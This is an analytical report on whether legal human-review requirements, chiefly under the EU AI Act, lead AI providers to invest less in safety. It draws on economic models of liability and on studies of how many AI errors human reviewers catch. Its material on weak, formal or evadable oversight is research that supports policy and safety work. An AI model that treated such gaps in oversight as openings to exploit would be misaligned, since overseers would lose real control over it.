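# Do human oversight requirements lower developers' investment in system safety?

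## The question, the parties and the rules that require human review

A human oversight requirement is a legal or contractual rule that a person must review an AI system's output or be able to override it. Lawmakers have written such rules for fields including criminal sentencing, welfare, hiring, credit and medical devices. The rules are meant to stop a system's mistakes before they harm anyone. There is much less research on whether the rules also change how carefully companies build the systems.

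A hospital might use software that looks for tumours on chest scans, marks suspicious areas and drafts a finding, which a radiologist must sign before it goes further. The company that makes the software decides how much to spend on better training data and on tests with scans from unfamiliar machines. That spending would remove some errors, but the radiologist would have caught some of them anyway. The hypothesis is that the company takes this into account and ships a less reliable product than it would without the signature rule.

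### The parties, and two meanings of "safe"

The provider, which many writers call the developer or vendor, is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the hospital. The reviewer is the person who checks, approves or can override the output, here the radiologist.

Provider and deployer are also legal categories in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI systems. *Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the definition of a provider, which includes a company that markets a system under its own name even if someone else developed it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes the definition of a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal use. A hospital that builds a scan reader for its own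 use is therefore both. It pays for the testing and the radiologist, so the concern that one company will rely on another's staff mostly doesn't apply.

System safety is how rarely the software produces harmful errors, before anyone corrects them. Combined safety is how rarely harm occurs once the software and the radiologist have both acted. The catch rate m, which connects the two, is the share of the software's harmful errors that the radiologist detects and stops. If the software makes harmful errors at rate p, they get through at rate p(1 − m).

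Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the software misses a tumour on 2 of every 100 scans and the radiologist catches 80% of those misses, so 0.4 per 100 go undetected. If the provider then cuts its testing and the software misses 5 per 100, two and a half times as many, the same radiologist leaves 1 per 100 undetected. Patients are still better off than they would be with the original software and no radiologist, when 2 per 100 would go undetected. In general, if the reviewer catches a share m of the errors, the system's error rate can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − m) before it cancels the benefit of the review. That factor is five at a catch rate of 80% and two at 50%.

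So showing that the provider invests less doesn't settle whether people are less safe. The arithmetic also overstates the benefit of review in one respect, because p(1 − m) doesn't count the errors a radiologist makes by overruling the software when it was right. And if no hospital would run the tool without a doctor, the right baseline is a doctor who reads the scans alone, rather than unreviewed software.

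### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules apply to the systems it classes as high-risk, and they divide the work between provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's suggestions. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

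Paragraph 2 of the article directs oversight in particular at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", which include duties on the system itself, such as risk management (Article 9) and accuracy (Article 15). On paper, then, human review supplements the safety of the system rather than replacing it. Paragraph 3 gives the provider more room, because it can meet the oversight duty with measures built into the system, measures it identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. To the extent that the provider relies on instructions to the hospital, the hospital pays for the safeguard.

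The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk, even in normal use, must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. This reporting duty could encourage investment in safety, contrary to the hypothesis. A radiologist who keeps finding the same kind of miss gives the provider error data it may not otherwise have had, which makes a fix cheaper.

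Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names automation bias only among the provider's duties, even though the bias depends partly on workload and working conditions, which the deployer controls. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely a requirement to notify users. They add that a provider could instead be tempted to comply by designing the system so that reviewers overrule it too often, leaving the deployer to bear the consequences of the extra mistakes. Either way, the provider can satisfy the oversight article without making the system more accurate.

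The phrase "human in the loop" also covers setups that differ greatly in how much a reviewer can do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three kinds. In the first, the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. In the second, the person completes the decision. In the third, the person and the machine pass the work back and forth. A radiologist who may only release or withhold the software's draft is in the first kind, where the reviewer can do the least. Chiodo and colleagues argue that EU law treats these differences too simply.

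Enforcement is harder still. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, interprets Article 14 as requiring that the person be able to override the system, not merely be present. (Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, so has a commercial interest in the subject.) A regulator can observe that the hospital assigned and trained someone, but can hardly observe whether that person would overturn a wrong output. If that is right, a provider could get the legal benefit of having a reviewer who catches almost no errors, which is the case where lower investment in safety does the most damage.

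As of December 2026 neither article applies yet. The high-risk duties for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit and education, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. Medical devices fall under Annex I, so the scan reader gets the later date if it counts as high-risk, which depends on whether device law requires an outside assessment. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

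Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

Oversight rules outside the high-risk regime are older. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world and sorts them by what they require of the human.

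Green found 41 documents through searches of recent legislation, scholarship and news. Twenty of them, all proposed or enacted laws, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Another fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, as Washington State does for government use of facial recognition, but none defines the word precisely. Ten of the 41 concern controversial American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. The counts cover only this collection, so they don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

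Drawing on research on reviewers, Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green also contends that putting a human formally in charge leads courts and agencies to accept tools they would otherwise reject or send back for improvement, and shifts blame for errors from vendors and agency heads to front-line staff. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, was imperfect. The court allowed judges to use the score in sentencing if they exercised discretion and saw a list of warnings, rather than exclude the score until its quality improved.

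The shift of blame is clearer in a Detroit case, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the human investigation. So did the police chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

This is good evidence about who takes the blame, and it makes the hypothesis more plausible, because a vendor that expects the detective to be blamed for a false match has less to lose from selling a poor matcher. But Green doesn't measure what any vendor spent on accuracy, or would have spent under a different rule, so this isn't evidence about investment. Green also observes that public agencies typically keep a human in high-stakes decisions already, so a ban on "solely" automated decisions changes nothing in many of the contested cases. That weakens a strong reading of the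 hypothesis, since vendors may well rely on the reviewer in those cases, but the law isn't the reason the reviewer is there.

Green proposes a two-stage alternative that he calls institutional oversight. First, an agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would weigh how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm performs in rigorous, transparent tests. If the plan relies on human reviewers, the agency would need experimental evidence that they can do the job, first from laypeople and then from practitioners, with monitoring after launch. Second, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

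The proposal binds government deployers but not private hospitals. It would affect providers through purchasing, because an agency that must show that an algorithm works before it can rely on human review has a reason to buy a more accurate algorithm.

### Four ideas that people run together

Risk compensation, moral hazard, free riding and substitution differ in who takes less care and why, but discussions of this subject often treat them as the same thing.

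| Idea | Who takes less care | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | The person who enjoys the protection | The same carelessness now costs that person less | A driver with better brakes drives faster |
| Moral hazard | A party whose losses fall on someone else | The party that bears the loss cannot fully observe the care | A provider skimps on testing because the hospital pays for missed tumours and cannot inspect the tests |
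| Free riding | Any contributor to a shared result | Each benefits from the others' effort without paying for it | Two doctors read every scan, and each skims because the other will look |
| Substitution | One party, when another takes or must take more | The other's care makes its own less worthwhile | A provider cuts testing because the radiologist would catch many of the errors |

The hypothesis is that when rules require human review, providers rely on it in place of some of their own investment in safety. Moral hazard can increase this substitution but isn't necessary for it. Even a provider that paid for every missed tumour, and whose testing everyone could inspect, would gain less from removing an error that the radiologist was going to catch. Liability can therefore remove the moral hazard and still leave some substitution. Substitution isn't always bad, since a radiologist may catch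 certain errors at lower cost than a provider can prevent them. Radiologists may also rely on the provider, reading less closely when the software is good.

In the opposite case, the two parties' care is complementary, so more care by one makes care by the other more worthwhile. The error reports under Article 26 might have this effect.

These distinctions limit what evidence from other fields can show. A finding that drivers speed up in safer cars describes the behavior of the people being protected. It is weak evidence about whether car makers would build worse brakes if the law required drivers to pay more attention.

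### What a direct test would need

Nobody appears to have measured AI providers' safety spending, or the error rates of their systems, before and after an oversight rule. A good study would measure both, because spending alone can mislead. A company can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work, and testing can become cheaper without becoming worse. The study should measure the error rate on cases the provider has not seen, before reviewers correct any errors. To assess harm as well as investment, it would need to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

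The study also needs a comparison group. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that error rates fall from 5% to 4% among products under a new review rule, and from 5% to 3% among similar products outside it. Both groups improved, but the rule would have reduced the improvement by one percentage point. A before-and-after study would miss this, which is probably the most likely mistake in a field where systems improve quickly. A study that only compared reviewed with unreviewed products could instead overstate the harm, because legislators tend to require review where they already distrust the system.

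Ideally, a regulator would assign the rule at random across similar products, announce it before providers make their main design decisions, and keep every other duty the same. Providers in the comparison group would have to sell only in markets without the rule, because a company that sells one model everywhere will design it for all its markets, and that would shrink the difference between the groups.

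The AI Act's staggered dates offer a weaker test. Annex III systems come under the rules eight months before Annex I products, and older systems can remain exempt. But Article 14 takes effect on the same day as the duties on accuracy and risk management. Those duties should increase investment, so the net change will not isolate the effect of human review. Older systems also remain exempt only while their design stays largely the same, which gives providers a reason unrelated to human review to leave them unchanged. A country that added or dropped the signature rule for scan readers without changing its accuracy rules would provide a much cleaner test.

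## Economic models of how much a provider invests when a person reviews

Without a test of that kind, claims about the incentive rest mostly on economic theory. A few recent papers model a company that decides how accurate to make an AI system when somebody else may catch its mistakes. These models can show which assumptions the hypothesis needs, which are fairly specific, but they can't show how much real providers spend on safety.

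### What a liable provider gains from accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option (an established drug, say) has a payoff of zero. The risky option (surgery) is worth V to the doctor. But with probability q the patient is in a bad state. Surgery then does harm worth H, and the doctor also suffers a loss d from damage to reputation and concern for the patient. Before choosing, the doctor can buy a recommendation from an AI system.

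The system is reliable with probability p, which the paper calls its accuracy (in the previous section, p was the error rate). A reliable system recommends correctly, while an unreliable one hallucinates and its recommendation is a coin flip, so a system with p = 0.5 is right 75% of the time. The doctor can check the output at a cost k, and the check exposes a hallucination with probability m, the catch rate. The provider can pay to raise accuracy above a baseline p0. Everyone knows the baseline, but only the provider knows how much it has raised accuracy.

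Surgery harms the patient only if the patient is in the bad state (probability q), the system hallucinates (probability 1 − p), and the coin lands on "operate" (probability 1/2). If nobody checks, the chance of harm is therefore q(1 − p)/2. If the doctor checks, harm also requires the doctor to miss the hallucination (probability 1 − m), so the chance falls to (1 − m)q(1 − p)/2.

Now suppose that the law makes the provider pay for the harm. Its expected bill is H times the chance of harm. A small increase in accuracy reduces that bill at a rate of qH/2 if nobody checks, and (1 − m)qH/2 if the doctor does. Each term has a simple reading:

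- q appears because a hallucinated "operate" does no harm to a patient for whom surgery was safe anyway.
- H is what the provider pays each time.
- The half is there because half of all hallucinations give the right advice by luck.
- The factor 1 − m is there because the provider saves nothing by removing a hallucination that the doctor was going to catch.

The provider keeps improving the system until a little more accuracy costs as much as it saves. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the saving is a fifth of what it would be without a reviewer, so the provider stops much sooner. Since the provider pays for every harm that occurs, it invests less because review substitutes for accuracy, not because of moral hazard.

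In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the doctor chooses whether to check, and no law requires it. But the provider's saving depends only on whether it expects a check and how good it expects the check to be, so the same formula should apply to a compulsory check that is equally good.

### A worked example

The paper draws one of its figures with q = 0.3, H = 20, m = 0.8 and a cost of 10[Δp(1 + p0)]²/2 for raising accuracy by Δp. At a baseline p0 of 0.5, the cost is 11.25(Δp)² and the marginal cost is 22.5Δp. The provider sets this marginal cost equal to its marginal gain, which is 3 without a check and 0.6 with one.

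| | No check | Check with m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal gain from accuracy | 3 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy the provider chooses | 0.633 | 0.527 |
| Chance of a hallucination | 0.367 | 0.473 |
| Chance of harm | 0.055 | 0.014 |

When a reviewer catches 80% of hallucinations, the provider's spending on accuracy falls by 96%, from 0.2 to 0.008. Hallucinations become 29% more common, but they would have to become five times as common to cancel the benefit of review, so the chance of harm still falls by about three quarters.

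That result depends on the reviewer actually having a catch rate of 0.8. If the provider expects that rate and chooses an accuracy of 0.527, but the true rate, m, is lower, the chance of harm is 0.071(1 − m). This exceeds the 0.055 chance of harm without review when m is below about 0.23. When m is between 0.23 and 0.8, patients are still safer than without review, but less safe than the provider assumed. Experiments can test whether real reviewers have a catch rate above 0.23.

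Review can also leave patients worse off when the provider predicts the catch rate correctly, if accuracy is cheap enough. Suppose that accuracy costs a third as much as in the example. With no reviewer, the provider raises accuracy to 0.9, and the chance of harm is 0.015. With a reviewer who catches half of all hallucinations, the provider stops at 0.7, and the chance of harm is 0.0225, which is 50% higher. The reviewer would have to catch more than 75% of hallucinations to reduce harm. With costs of this quadratic form, correctly anticipated review can raise harm only if the provider would have removed more than half of the baseline hallucinations without it. The concern is therefore greatest for systems whose errors can be greatly reduced by spending more.

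These numbers illustrate the provider's marginal condition, but they are not an equilibrium of the paper. The same figure in the paper has V = 4 and d = 4, and a doctor with those stakes and no liability wouldn't check. Even if the doctor knew the recommendation was worthless, the expected loss from operating would be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, against a benefit of 4, so the doctor has no reason to learn anything that might stop the operation. The provider would foresee this and choose 0.633. If d were 20 instead, the paper's conditions imply that the doctor would check voluntarily and the provider would choose 0.527 in equilibrium.

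### Who pays for the harm

The results above assume that the provider is liable. If only the doctor is liable, De Chiara and colleagues find that the provider invests nothing (their Remark 3). The doctor can't see how accurate the system is, so the price depends on the accuracy the doctor expects. Once the price is set, spending on accuracy would only reduce the provider's profit, so it spends nothing. The doctor anticipates this and pays only for baseline accuracy.

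Zero investment by the provider doesn't necessarily mean more harm. With the figure's numbers and a baseline accuracy of 0.5, a liable doctor checks, and the chance of harm is 0.015. A liable provider raises accuracy to 0.633, but the doctor stops checking and the chance of harm is 0.055. Their combined profit, after paying for the harm, is also higher when the doctor is liable (1.12 against 0.99). The ranking reverses as the technology improves, because a good enough system needs less checking and only a liable provider will improve it further. With these numbers, the switch comes at a baseline of about 0.65.

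The zero-investment result does not hold if the system's accuracy is public. The doctor then pays more for a more accurate system, and the provider, as the only seller, collects the whole benefit. The provider therefore invests efficiently even though the doctor bears all the liability (Remark 5).

Review also reduces the incentive much less in this case. With the figure's numbers, the marginal value of accuracy to a liable doctor is 4.4 without a check and 3.08 with one, a drop of 30% rather than 80%. The drop is smaller because accuracy does more for the doctor than prevent harm. A doctor who discovers a hallucination falls back on the safe option and gives up an operation that might have gone well, and a more accurate system causes fewer of these losses. A provider concerned only with paying damages ignores this benefit, while one that sells to informed buyers is paid for it. The size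 of the substitution therefore depends heavily on why the provider cares about accuracy, and the factor 1 − m describes the case where review reduces the incentive most.

The paper's closest rule to an oversight requirement makes the doctor liable unless the doctor checked, in which case the provider is liable. Doctors then check more often than is efficient, because checking shifts liability to the provider. If courts can verify what the check found, or if the doctor has enough to lose personally, the provider invests at most the smaller, "reviewed" amount. If the system is good enough that the doctor chooses not to check, the provider is not liable and invests nothing.

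Once this rule is available, making the doctor solely liable can be strictly best only under four conditions (Proposition 4). Checking must be worth its cost, the baseline must be in a middle range, the doctor's personal stake must be small, and courts must be unable to verify what the check found. The last two conditions can make the check a formality, where the doctor checks to shift the liability, finds a hallucination, and operates anyway. Bauer raised a similar problem about enforcing Article 14.

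A formality of this kind need not reduce the provider's investment. If the provider knows the review stops nothing and must pay for the harm, it gains the full qH/2 from accuracy. A useless review is dangerous when the provider believes it works or when it relieves the provider of liability.

De Chiara and colleagues show that a higher catch rate may lead the provider to choose an inefficiently low accuracy (Proposition 3). A doctor who relied on the system unchecked may start to check it once checks work better, and the provider then drops from the larger investment to the smaller one. Sometimes that is a sensible division of labour. But the provider ignores the doctor's benefit, so it may invest less even when the extra accuracy would have been worth more to the two of them together than it cost. That outcome is inefficient in terms of total value, which includes the doctor's time and the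 operations forgone, so patients may still suffer less harm than before. The same proposition shows that a doctor with more reputation at stake can also end up with a less accurate system. Such a doctor may refuse to follow any system below a certain accuracy, and a provider that can't credibly promise to reach it gives up on improving the system.

Splitting the damages between doctor and provider doesn't avoid the trade-off. If the doctor pays a share γ, the provider's gain under review is (1 − γ)(1 − m)qH/2. If the doctor pays half and the catch rate is 80%, the provider gains a tenth of what it would gain if it were fully liable and there were no review.

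The model has one provider and assumes that both parties can afford to pay the damages. It leaves out contracts in which payments depend on whether harm occurs or whether the doctor checked. De Chiara and colleagues note that a provider can voluntarily take on liability, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output. They suggest that this can commit a provider to invest. If so, a buyer who can't observe accuracy could still get a more accurate system by insisting on such a promise.

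### Buyers who misjudge accuracy

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, making the user bear all the liability gives the provider exactly the right incentive. The two papers differ mainly in what the buyer knows. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that buyers will pay more for a system when it improves, so the price passes the cost of harm back to the provider. De Chiara and colleagues find the same when accuracy is public.

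The division of labour is also slightly different. The AI predicts whether a patient has a disease, and the doctor's effort reveals whether this particular patient would benefit from treatment. The doctor can veto a recommended treatment, but if the AI wrongly reports no disease, the patient goes untreated whatever the doctor does. Review doesn't reduce the value of avoiding these missed diagnoses, so it can't remove the provider's whole incentive to invest, even if the doctor's judgment is perfect.

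The result no longer holds when users overestimate the system's accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana show that the provider may then invest too little or too much, depending on how much perceived accuracy rises when true accuracy rises. As an invented example, suppose users believe that a system with 80% accuracy has 90%, and that one with 90% has 95%. They see a gain of five points where the real gain is ten, so the provider is paid for only half of its improvement and invests too little. If users instead exaggerate each improvement, the provider invests too much.

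The paper treats both cases as possible. The first may be more common among good systems, for a reason the paper doesn't give. Perceived accuracy can't exceed 100%, so when a buyer already overrates a system, its perceived accuracy has less room to rise than its real accuracy. Over the remaining range, perceived gains must therefore be smaller than real ones on average, though an individual improvement could still raise perceived accuracy more than real accuracy.

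Moving some liability to the provider doesn't reliably fix the underinvestment. It gives the provider a direct reason to improve the system. But users put in less effort when the system is more accurate, and a liable provider pays part of the damages that result. This second effect discourages investment in accuracy, and the model doesn't determine which effect is larger in general. The provider in this model invests less because its reviewers would relax, whereas in De Chiara and colleagues' model it invests less because reviewers are vigilant.

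A negligence rule would make the provider liable only if the system's accuracy falls below a set level. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that regulators may not know the right level, that courts may struggle to observe how much the provider invested, and that a minimum does not reduce investment by a provider that already invests too much.

An earlier companion paper, *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024), shows that a liability rule that makes the provider invest can still leave society worse off if it prices some users out. In the model, the provider chooses how many situations its system can handle without a person. Users pay less attention as the system handles more, and some don't realise this (25% in the paper's numerical example). The provider sells a less autonomous system if users bear the harm. If the provider bears the harm, it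 sells the more autonomous system, which is better for society if everyone uses it. But the provider then earns more by raising its price until the unaware users stop buying (a profit of 2 rather than 1). This brings the total cost to society to 48, against 41 if everyone used the less autonomous system.

### When another company must meet a safety floor

Providers can also rely on another company's safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an upstream firm that develops general-purpose AI and a specialist downstream firm that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The upstream firm moves first and brings safety to a level β0, at a cost of c0β0². The downstream firm then raises it to β1, at a cost of c1(β1 − β0)². The finished product earns rβ1, which the two firms share. A regulator can set a safety floor for either firm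 or both. Either firm can walk away if it would lose money, and then neither earns anything.

When c0 = c1 = r = 1 and each firm receives half of the revenue, each firm without regulation adds safety until the cost of a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. The upstream firm raises safety to 0.25, and the downstream firm adds another 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. Each firm earns 0.1875.

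Now the regulator requires the downstream firm to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the product had already achieved. The upstream firm can keep investing 0.25 and earn 0.1875, or it can invest nothing and leave the downstream firm to provide all 0.49. That would cost the downstream firm 0.2401 and bring in 0.245, so it would stay in business with almost no profit. The upstream firm would also earn 0.245, which is more than 0.1875, so it cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

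The floor works this way because it changes what the upstream firm's effort buys. Without a floor, one more unit of upstream safety means one more unit in the finished product. With a floor that the downstream firm is only just meeting, the same unit merely saves the downstream firm some work. The fall of 0.01 is small, but other floors give a larger one. The formulas in the paper yield the following, with the revenue share still at one half:

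| Floor on the downstream firm | Upstream investment | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Floors of up to 0.375 change nothing. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire, and the worst of them reduces the product's safety by almost a quarter. A floor at or above 0.50 can't backfire, because the finished product has to meet it. But in the row for 0.60, the upstream firm cuts its investment by about 80% while the product becomes safer. Laufer and colleagues define backfiring in terms of final safety, so the hypothesis about providers' investment can be true over a much wider range of floors than their backfiring result covers.

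How far upstream investment falls depends on the assumption that the revenue share is fixed. In the original version of the paper, the firms bargain over revenue after the regulator announces the floor, and the appendix works through this same floor of 0.49. If the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit, the upstream firm's share rises from 0.5 to 351/400, or about 88%. The downstream firm then can't afford to do all the work, so the upstream firm has to invest 0.245 to keep it in business. Final safety is 0.49 whether the share is fixed or bargained, but with bargaining, upstream investment hardly changes. A revised version from June 2025 takes the share as given. Real contracts probably fall between these cases, since firms can renegotiate but not every time a rule changes.

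The effect extends beyond this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs and any split that gives both firms something, some weak floor on the downstream firm backfires. They also find that a floor on the upstream firm alone never backfires in a fuller version of the game, where the firms invest in performance as well as safety. In that version, floors on both firms can backfire if they are weak and fall mainly on the downstream firm.

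Well-chosen minimum safety levels for both firms can also leave everyone better off. If the upstream firm must reach 0.5 and the downstream firm must reach 1, final safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Without the rules, neither firm would go that far. The upstream firm knows that the downstream firm would add only 0.25 whatever it had promised, so it can rely on a promise to add more only if regulation enforces it.

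The downstream party in this game is a company, so applying the result to a human reviewer is an inference. Laufer lends it some support by listing human review among the downstream company's safety choices in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article about the paper that appeared after its publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He adds that the model doesn't measure any existing law.

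There are two reasons for caution about this inference. First, the downstream firm in the model can always add enough safety to reach the floor if it is willing to pay, but a radiologist who catches 80% of errors can't decide to catch 99% because the software got worse. Second, the floor in the model is a required result, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't set how safe the system and its overseers must be together. If a hospital had to keep missed tumours below a certain rate, the software company could rely on the hospital to make up any shortfall, much as in the model. The company couldn't rely on that if the rule only required a radiologist to sign.

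### Cases where review leaves investment alone or raises it

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, if buyers can't judge accuracy and the provider pays for none of the harm, the provider invests only the baseline amount with or without a reviewer, so an oversight rule can't lower its investment. The hypothesis therefore applies to providers that already have a reason to invest, for instance because they are liable or because buyers can compare test results. A study of products with neither incentive might find no effect, but that wouldn't show that review has no effect elsewhere.

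Review can also raise investment by making a product profitable to sell. Suppose the provider in the worked example is liable and d = 20, but baseline accuracy is only 0.3. If nobody could check the output, the provider would lose about 1.0 on the sale, mostly in damages, so it would withdraw the product and invest nothing. With a doctor who catches 80% of hallucinations, it makes a profit of about 0.28 and raises accuracy from 0.30 to about 0.34. This may well describe much of medical AI today, where few hospitals would accept an unreviewed tool. Review raises investment here compared with withdrawing the product, although an unreviewed product would get more investment than a reviewed one if anybody sold it.

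The models use a single catch rate, but reviewers find some errors much more easily than others. The formula can be applied to each kind of error separately, using the catch rate for that kind. Suppose that doctors notice 95% of invented citations but only 10% of subtly misread scans, and that removing either kind of error would be worth 3 to the provider without review, as in the example. The provider's gain is then 0.15 for work on citations and 2.7 for work on misread scans. It would neglect the obvious errors and keep working on the subtle ones, which is roughly what a regulator would want. A total error count would then be misleading, since it could rise while fewer errors reached patients. This extension assumes that the provider knows which errors reviewers miss, and it may not, because unnoticed errors go unreported.

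The error reports under Article 26 could also raise investment by making accuracy cheaper. But in the worked example, at a catch rate of 80%, the reports would have to cut the cost of accuracy to a fifth of its original level before the provider chose the same accuracy as it would without a reviewer.

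## How many errors reviewers catch, and how that changes as systems improve

A provider that cuts its testing because it expects a reviewer to catch errors is relying on a particular catch rate. If it plans for 80% and the reviewer catches 40%, three times as many errors get through as it expected. In the previous section's worked example, a true catch rate below about 23% left patients less safe than they would have been with no review.

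### Catch rates in recent studies

Many studies report how often wrong advice misled someone as a share of all decisions, not the share of wrong advice that reviewers caught. The reported figure is small whenever the AI is usually right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. Accuracy improved more often than it fell with AI, and wrong advice led to an error in only 0.2% of observations. That figure could be low because the pathologists rejected most of the wrong advice or because they received very little of it. Their review would protect patients from a worse system only in the first case.

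The equivalent figure in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is about 7%, for experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. The advice did slightly more harm than good, leading the experts to abandon 38 correct judgments and fix 29 wrong ones.

The dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out a catch rate. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

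On 48 occasions the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). The published counts imply that CORA was also wrong on 44 questions that the physician had already got wrong, and none of those ended in a correct answer. The catch rate should include both groups, so the physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, or 34%.

Giving CORA to the physicians cut their errors by about 40%. But the counts imply that CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, so the physicians with CORA made about 39% more errors than CORA would have made alone. In 67 cases, their final answer was wrong when CORA's was right. Exam questions probably understate what doctors add, since doctors can question and examine real patients. Still, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two randomised trials, by Goh and colleagues (2025) and Everett and colleagues (2026).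 Doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

The physicians were also much more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought none of CORA's citations supported its wrong one. They kept it in 23 of those 25 cases, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation did support the wrong answer. These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder. If the effect is real, the provider influences how many errors reviewers catch as well as how many the system makes, because a feature that makes correct answers more convincing can do the same for wrong ones.

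Other recent catch rates vary widely:

- In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.
- In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person supervised a team of AI agents through three experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of their errors.
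- *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects figures on omissions. Clinicians in a study by Bedi and colleagues found 50.4% of them with the source document alongside. Twelve radiologists studied by Shen and colleagues found between 42% and 92% of missing words, with an average of 61.8%.

The X-ray figures make the person's review look less effective than it was, because the agents caught many of their own errors. Of the errors that an agent had not caught itself, the person often found about as many as the lead agent, and they were different ones. For example, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one material structure and away from another, which led the agents to correct a bias in how they chose what to measure.

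The tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but none of these groups caught 80% of the errors. The radiologists' range suggests that the rate depends a good deal on who is reviewing. Outside an experiment, a provider will often not know the rate. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove because for many decisions nobody can establish what the right outcome was.

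### Do people pay less attention to better AI?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people pay less attention as the AI improves. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software job and had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a known right answer.

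Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and recruiters had eight practice rounds with the AI and feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main results cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

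| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a large difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups opened about the same number of sections, so recruiters with the weaker AI seem to have thought for longer about much the same information.

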